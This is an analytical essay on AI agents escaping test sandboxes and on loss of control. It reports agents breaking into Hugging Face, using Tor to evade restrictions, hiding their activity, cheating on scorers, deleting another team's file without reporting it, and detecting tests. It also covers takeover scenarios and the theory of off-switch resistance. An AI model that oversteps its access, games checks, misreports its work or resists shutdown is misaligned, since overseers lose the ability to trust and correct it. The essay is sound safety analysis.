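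A badly sealed sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them carried on after recognising that the attack was out of scope. Anthropic first gave an operational explanation for its own incidents, but withdrew much of it after re-running them. Axios reported that Meta had also disclosed break-ins by its models during testing, which makes it less likely that one company's unlucky setup was to blame. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

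### How close was this to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, speaking for herself, not METR. According to Techdirt, she had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately, and the scale of the cooperation surprised her. She considers the attack a major warning shot and fears that the next one may be harder to see.

Cotra wrote that the attack felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with agents taking over the AI company itself. Her starting point was the reward hacking that people knew about six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that its program passed. She was judging how far the agents' behaviour had moved, not the chance of a takeover or how much of the necessary power the agents had.

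Cotra later explained that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a rogue deployment, in which they keep running inside a company without its knowledge. Those agents could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could end up running it, at a time when governments and armies might also depend on the same AI systems. At the end of August, Cotra thought agents would probably be *capable* of setting up a rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027.

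That forecast is the most useful part, because researchers can test for the capability. I trust the halfway estimate much less. Nobody has a way to measure how far cheating on a test is from taking over a company, and the remaining steps could be far harder than the ones so far. They would also require agents that hide from people for months, whereas OpenAI's agents rarely wrote about hiding from people.

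Cotra accepts that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but argues that they easily could have been if they had focused on human investigators instead of the automated scorer. This is at least partly right, since their faked entries ended up in the transcripts that the investigators read. But the fakes METR found were easy to spot, and briefly making one command look like another falls far short of hiding a whole operation.

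### Containing an agent and controlling it

After the summer's break-ins, AI companies moved quickly to lock down their test environments. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026), who also co-wrote IST's February report, warns that this isn't enough. Verma argues that people can't contain or control what they can't see, and that their ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do.

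A sandbox limits where an agent can act, but control also requires that the agent does what people want within those limits, or that somebody notices when it doesn't. In a hacking test, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access, so they could go beyond what they had permission to do without having to escape. Bhushan (2026) reports in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that AISI ran the test 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet.

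In the most serious run, the agent also tried to mislead people. According to AISI's account, quoted by Techdirt, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code, and considered carrying on under a new identity. AISI was first alerted because the agent had used Tor, software that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent that hadn't needed Tor might have gone on for longer.

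Containment still has the big advantage that it doesn't require understanding the agent. A properly sealed test would have prevented every incident in the table, whatever caused the models' behavior. But companies can only seal off agents that don't need access to the outside world. Customers want agents that can send email, spend money and change code, and an agent with those permissions can do a lot of damage without exceeding them.

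### Which senses the incidents meet

OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents both meet the Senate bill's definition. That isn't saying much, since so would a great deal of routine misbehaviour.

Under IST's definition, the answer depends on what it means to be "able" to constrain an agent. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but it didn't know about the attack. OpenAI took about sixteen times as long to discover it as the agents took to get from their first command on Hugging Face's servers to administrator-level access. A company can't stop an attack it doesn't know about, so I think OpenAI did temporarily lose control of these agents in practice. It regained control by shutting them down and rebuilding the systems they had compromised, though nobody can undo the copying of Hugging Face's private data.

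Anthropic's incidents were a milder case of the same thing. Nobody was supervising the models closely enough to intervene, but each model worked alone and every run ended. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 kept trying to quit and the system around it prevented it from stopping, which is close to the opposite of what people usually fear.

The incidents only partly fit Bengio's passive loss of control, because OpenAI's staff hadn't given up on oversight. They investigated alerts, took the package store offline and made repairs, but their oversight was poor at several important moments.

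Formal definitions can also be hard to apply here because all of this began in tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 is for signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations, which is where OpenAI's agents were supposed to be. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in real use, at least three warning signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The Hugging Face attack belongs at Level 1 based on where it started, but it comes close to Level 4 because it had all of these features except widespread incidents in real use.

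The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July, has a similar gap. They named the Hugging Face attack as an example of the problem, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report a loss-of-control scenario only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) The attack began in a structured test, so the developer might not have had to report it. The draft dates from 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, which may explain why its drafters assumed that tests stay contained.

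The incidents fall well short of Russell's threshold, at which a system achieves its objectives regardless of what people want. The agents succeeded only at the break-in, although OpenAI writes that they "successfully completed" their objectives. They wanted a reliable way to fool the scorer, and METR never saw them find one. Many stopped running before they could finish, so they might have found one eventually. Even so, people shut the agents down, and the agents had no control over that.

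The incidents can't settle whether the world has passed Russell's earlier point. They are strong evidence that two leading companies hadn't solved the control problem by the summer of 2026, but they don't show how long a solution will take or how soon uncontrollable systems might arrive. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't estimate the timing either, though it cautions that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

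## Are newer agents easier or harder to keep under control?

Anthropic's newest models break rules in tests much less often than Claude Mythos 5, the model that published malicious software on PyPI. OpenAI's newest models rarely cheat. But leading agents are more capable than they were in the summer, so a single lapse could do more harm. Whether they are easier to control overall depends on how closely their behavior in ordinary use matches the test results, and on how fast that use grows.

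### Longer tasks

METR tracks models' capability by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and defined it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to the model. A model with a time horizon of five hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person five hours. The model may need much less time, and a long time horizon doesn't show whether it follows the rules.

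In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which is just under fourfold annual growth.

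In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure was close to her original guess, although METR has changed its tasks, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Estimates at this length are also rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had so few very long tasks.

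Longer tasks make agents harder to control even if the chance of misbehavior per action stays the same. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something prohibited with each action, regardless of what it did before. The chance that it does so at least once is about 1% over 100 actions and nearly 10% over 1,000.

The gains are uneven, though. METR also had models design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The six included Fable 5.2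 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's overall index of capability.

This unevenness is little reassurance about hacking, because it is easy to check whether an attacker got into a system.

### The UK's hardest hacking test

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test called The Last Ones, in which it had to take over a small, weakly defended company network. AISI, which built the test, estimated that its 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

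AISI has since built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI published results for three OpenAI models:

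| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while both newer models succeeded in every attempt they finished. The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen before in its simulated networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold for much longer.

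The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards against hacking were off. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could do this with GPT-6.2 Astra, or that the model would beat an alert security team.

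They are more relevant to the companies' own testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had also turned off their usual safeguards when their models attacked outsiders, and nobody was watching those models closely. A sandbox strong enough to contain GPT-5.6 Sol may not be strong enough to contain GPT-6.2 Astra.

Containment has improved too. After Mythos 5 targeted a real software maintainer during a test, AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. It then tightened limits on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

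These defences may have to keep up with faster progress, because models increasingly help to build their successors. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

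### Fewer broken rules

The evidence on behaviour is more encouraging. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

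The low rate is more likely due to a change in how Anthropic trains its models than to a lack of skill. Lack of skill is unlikely because METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. However, training aimed at one kind of misbehaviour may do less to reduce other kinds.

Gray Swan, a security startup, covers more developers and a wider range of misbehaviour. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams.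 It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan has tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
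| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. The developer seems to matter at least as much as the release date, but models from the same developer can also differ. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A later fix to an open-weight model won't reach copies people have already downloaded.

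An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2.

Cheating is hard to count. Researchers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both can be unreliable. Efroni's solution is to plant loopholes and have software automatically detect when an agent uses one. Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't help much. When AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

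### From tests to ordinary use

A lower rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents, because agents may be run more often. At rates of 39% and 3.1%, Mythos 5 would use outside credentials or files about 390 times in 1,000 runs like Anthropic's, and Mythos 5.2 would do so about 620 times in 20,000. The rate fell by a factor of about 12.6, so incidents will increase if the number of comparable runs grows by more than that. If runs doubled every four months, they would grow that much in about 15 months.

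Anthropic weakened its sandbox so that models could reach things they weren't supposed to use, but most ordinary tasks, such as tidying a spreadsheet, give an agent no such opportunity. If one ordinary task in 1,000 did, and the model took the opportunity 3.1% of the time, it would break the rules in about 31 tasks per million. The "one in 1,000" is invented, and the real proportion probably changes as people give agents harder tasks and more permissions.

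User reports don't provide that number either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe and labelled 237 as involving unauthorised access. The reports are unverified, and there is no count of the tasks that went well. People are also much more likely to post about a deleted database than about a task that went smoothly.

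Test results for a single agent may be especially misleading when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The habit carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

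Vaid then connected agents in networks of 256. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The Hugging Face attack spread similarly through a message board, but its agents also shared tools and gave each other assignments, so it was harder to tell why each one had joined. Vaid could isolate the effect of seeing another agent cheat by changing only what the agents saw.

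Even a very low rate of cheating is therefore less reassuring. If each of 100 agents independently has a 0.8% chance of cheating, there is about a 55% chance that at least one will. A single cheating agent may be enough to cause a wider problem if the others react as Vaid's agents did.

All the test results are harder to interpret if models can tell when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices a test may do what it thinks the testers expect, so it might misbehave more often when it believes nobody is testing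 it.

Anthropic's 3.1% figure could also be too high. Mythos 5 concluded that its surroundings were staged and then attacked real systems, so some models may behave worse when they suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 also only considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than being convinced of it. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that 3.1% is too low, but it does mean that nobody should treat 3.1% as a forecast of the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic itself says the model's suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

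### The models that companies haven't released

Axios reported on 24 November in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

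OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point, because most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI never planned to release.

The employees have seen models that the public can't test, though their fears aren't measurements, and people who worry about safety may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Their account is compatible with the falling rates in published tests, because companies choose which models to release. If companies hold back the worst-behaved models, the released ones can keep improving while the strongest internal ones become harder to control. OpenAI, for instance, had already shelved a model in September after it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported. Holding a model back is also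 a form of control, and it shows that the company's tests can catch at least some problems.

### The case against extrapolating

Some researchers doubt that any of this leads to a lasting loss of control. One is B. Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. In Warrier's Rediff interview, *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity* (2026), he says he sees no "clean path" from AI development to human extermination, because many decisions have to come before an AI system can affect the physical world.

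The same reasoning applies to a lasting loss of control. An agent needs computers, electricity and permissions, all of which people provide and can withdraw.

The incidents give the sceptics some support. The lack of a phone number held up Mythos 5 for most of its run, and Hugging Face locked out its attackers within days. The poor results on judgement also support the sceptics, because an agent that can't yet do office work to an employee's standard would probably struggle to run a secret operation for months.

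A rough calculation shows why this argument is appealing. If a lasting loss of control requires ten separate decisions to favor the agent, and each has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten do is less than 0.1%.

However, that calculation gives the agent only one attempt at each step. With five attempts per step and the same 50% chance each time, it would get through all ten steps about 73% of the time. This estimate favors the agent, since a failed attempt may alert someone. But hundreds of agents tried different routes in July, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that they had broken into Hugging Face.

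The calculation also treats the ten decisions as independent. If the same AI model writes the code, reviews it and monitors the result, one flaw could affect all three tasks. Cotra's takeover scenario depends on this kind of overlap. In that scenario, the agents would keep their hardware and permissions because the company still wanted the work done.

The sceptics are right that neither a doubling time for software tasks nor a break-in that people stopped can predict a takeover. Two years of falling cheating rates wouldn't rule out a takeover either. The sceptics' argument is strongest while people still make the decisions that agents depend on. A company could check how far that remains true by counting how many of its agents' payments, code changes and requests for access still need a person's approval.

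## Would a machine unsure of its goals let itself be switched off?

Requiring a person's approval keeps an agent under control only if the agent accepts a refusal, and Russell's technical remedy aims to give it a reason to do so. In the ERR interview, according to Daily Baltic, he proposed designing AI systems to remain uncertain about their goals, and to put humanity's interests ahead of an individual user's when they lack information. Unlike a machine that is sure of its goal, one that might have the goal wrong can learn something from a person who tries to stop it.

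### The assistance game

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) summarises the design in three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell and his Berkeley colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a person and a machine that both receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants, which only the person knows at the start. The machine assigns a probability to each thing the person might want and updates those probabilities as it watches the person act.

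Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a flight to London. A machine with the fixed objective "find the cheapest flight" will book one that leaves at four in the morning if it is the cheapest. In an assistance game, a booking the person hates gets the machine no reward, so it does better to ask, or to notice that the person has never taken a flight before nine. The person may also act partly to teach the machine, such as by rejecting one bad option early.

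Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a model for fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends instead on what the person actually wants, so the machine gains nothing by deceiving them.

### Why uncertainty gives the machine a reason to wait

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied this model to shutdown. The machine has a plan worth some amount U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the plan and waiting. The person then either allows the plan, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

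Suppose the machine thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. If the person never makes a mistake, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 | 2.8 |
| Switch off | – | 0 |
| Defer | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Deferring beats acting by 3.2, which is the 40% chance of losing 8 that the person removes.

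The same thing happens with any beliefs about U. A person who never errs allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring yields either U or 0, whichever is larger. That can't be worse than always getting U or always getting 0. If the machine thinks the plan could be good and could also be bad, deferring is strictly better than both. The advantage over the next best choice, written Δ, is

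Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first term is what the machine gains compared with switching itself off, and the second is what it gains compared with acting. In the example, the terms are 6 and 3.2, so Δ is 3.2.

The result holds only if the person's decision carries information about whether the plan is good. If random power cuts stopped the plan 40% of the time, whether it was good or bad, waiting would be worth only 60% of 2.8, or about 1.7, and the machine would do better to act at once. It therefore has a reason to protect itself against random power cuts, but not against its user switching it off.

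Russell warns about machines with fixed objectives. Such a machine, if certain that its plan is worth +10, gains nothing by deferring to a person who can switch it off. If the person is sure to let the plan go ahead, deferring and acting are both worth 10. If the person might wrongly stop it, deferring is worth less.

### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

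0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

This is more than the 2.8 from acting only while e is below about 0.35. That is a generous margin, since the machine would still consult someone who was wrong a third of the time. But the margin shrinks quickly as the machine becomes more confident in its plan:

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|
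| 60% | 35% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

They also modelled a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer becomes

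Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine therefore defers more readily when it is very uncertain and the person's decisions track the plan's value closely, and less readily when it expects the plan to be very good and the person to stop it often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

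Extreme uncertainty would make a machine less useful, because a machine with no idea what people want can't tell which plans are worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more options. Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 suggests that companies may not want to accept that loss.

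### A machine that has learnt enough

The best-known objection is that the machine's uncertainty about its goals eventually runs out. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell.

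A machine that learns human preferences by a flawed rule might conclude that people want the universe filled with paperclips, and be unsure only about the colour. When its alarmed programmers reach for the off switch, it learns that it may have picked the wrong colour. By its own reckoning, being switched off is better than making paperclips in the wrong colour, but resisting, finding out their favourite colour and then carrying on is better still. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now, even though it is still uncertain.

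Russell replied that the example assumes a machine that has ruled out the truth from the start. A sensible machine would give some probability to every plausible account of what people want, and would act cautiously and ask permission while it still had more to learn. He saw no problem with a machine that merely wants to keep observing if that is guaranteed to be harmless; otherwise, the machine again has a reason to ask. He added that a machine whose final estimate of human preferences was 0.1% off would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

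Yudkowsky answered that a machine still unsure of its goals would stop deferring to people if it expected that further evidence wouldn't settle its doubts. He also thinks any learning rule anyone can currently write down would end up far from what people value.

Astral Codex Ten identifies the central question as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. People lose little if a machine that has learnt the right preferences stops deferring to them, but if it has learnt the wrong ones, the off switch fails just when they need it. Neither side offered evidence about how wrong a learnt model would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged part of the problem in the original paper. In their off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. They noted that a machine with other sources of information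 might disable its switch, learn what it needed from those sources and then decide for itself.

### A bug in the preferences

An ordinary programming mistake could also make a machine go wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey describes a machine that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus sign should be, in which case the machine would value the risky option at either 2 or 54.

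The faulty machine is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but both of the values it considers possible are higher than 1, so it takes the risky option and ignores an order to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty *and* the true value is −50. This creates an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can hope to gain from the machine the rest of the time, so they would be better off without it.

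Hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown order makes it worth having again. The person can order the safe option and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the button works, it will, and the problem returns.

Carey therefore recommends a shutdown module small and simple enough for people to verify, which would work even if the rest of the program was wrong. The machine must also have no reason to remove it. Russell has made a related proposal, a cryptographic shutdown mechanism, which suggests that he isn't relying on uncertainty alone.

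### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, shows what happens without that assumption.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only they know which. The machine has a program that will do the job, written for one version or the other, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

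| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks first, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the program is worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should agree. This strategy has an expected value of 1. The expected value rises to 1.75 if the machine asks only about the version 2.0 program and runs the version 1.0 program, which can do little harm, without asking. The best strategy therefore sometimes denies the person a veto, even though both players want the same thing and the person reasons perfectly.

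The obvious fix is for the machine to tell the person which program it has. Garber and colleagues prove that this works if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, because the person can then make every decision. But partial fixes can make the machine defer less often, whether they allow a limited amount of communication, give the person more information or give the machine less.

Full disclosure is also hard to achieve with real agents, because an agent that waited for someone to read all its information before acting would be of little use.

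In the file example, the machine bypasses the person for the person's own benefit. That is fine if the machine has the values in the table right, but people want an off switch partly because it might have them wrong.

### Mistaken signals and strange starting beliefs

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the theory of rational choice behind the theorem. The theorem assumes that machines maximise expected value and are certain to update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Some designers may prefer machines that give extra weight to the worst case, and such machines can rationally avoid information because it might mislead them. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real machines will have to approximate it. A machine that gives any probability to updating incorrectly can sometimes rationally turn down free information.

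Neth's other objection applies even to an ideally rational machine. It adapts Russell's example of an assistant called Rob, who is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. In Neth's version, Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. Because asking adds at most 0.5, Rob does better to book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misrepresents her preferences. Alice might mishear the question, lie or not know what she wants.

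One reply is that Rob is right not to ask, because if he is that confident, Alice's refusal would probably be a mistake. Neth accepts this if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If the machine's obedience depends on its starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard.

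The size of the possible harm also matters. If a machine is 99% sure its plan is worth +10 and sees a 1% chance of losing 8, it stops deferring once the person errs more than 0.8% of the time. If the possible loss is 1,000, it will defer to someone who is wrong almost half the time. A machine that takes unlikely disasters seriously therefore has a strong reason to ask before doing anything drastic. The danger is a machine that doesn't recognise the disaster as one. In another of Russell's examples, which Neth borrows, a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange, and a machine that considers the colour of the sky unimportant won't ask before going ahead.

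Bad starting beliefs can cause trouble even in a simple game. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Lazarski and Fisac describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. The shape the person wants needs a block at the side next. The other shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes the person acts as if building alone.

Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure of the wrong shape. The person puts a block at the side, which doubles the odds of the right shape, but the robot is still about 67% sure of the wrong one and completes it. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot completes the wrong shape by adding one at the side. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person can't build anything that will stop it from completing that shape.

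Lazarski and Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that people choose their actions partly to communicate. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put a block on top to make that clear, so the robot can infer the right shape from a block at the side. They prove that this works in games where one action can be enough to show what the person wants, which is true of few real tasks.

### Can language models play assistance games?

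Nobody writes starting beliefs into a language model, as a designer can with a block-building robot. Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2022 that the training of a modern AI system has no natural place to add uncertainty about human preferences. Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and that future systems might combine it with more programmable methods. Language models are deep learning systems, so he largely concedes the point for today's agents.

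Researchers have made progress with the kind of combination he described. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it what the house should look like. This assistance game had more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier ones. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next actions, and a search program uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves.

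With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the actions the person needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only about 3%. Real players gave the new assistant an average of 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The new assistant also learnt from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the other extra blocks.

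This shows that assistance games can work in fairly complex settings, but the experiments didn't test whether the assistant would accept shutdown. A shortcut can also easily undermine the design. To make an earlier training method work better, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

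Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined how to train a language model this way. One model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over many messages, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They left this for future work.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) applies assistance games to language models without further training. Its system, REVOIR, decides whether an agent should ask the user a question or get on with the task. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how much better the agent would do with each answer, and subtracts a penalty for bothering the user. The agent asks only if the estimated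 result is better than acting immediately. This is the same comparison as in the off-switch game, with a question in place of the switch.

On a test of planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and they asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason, which is worrying for agents that reason for hours before they act.

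However, another language model played the users, and the test measured helpfulness rather than obedience. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also put the uncertainty into a procedure around the model and left the model unchanged. If training has taught the model to exploit loopholes, the procedure doesn't remove that tendency.

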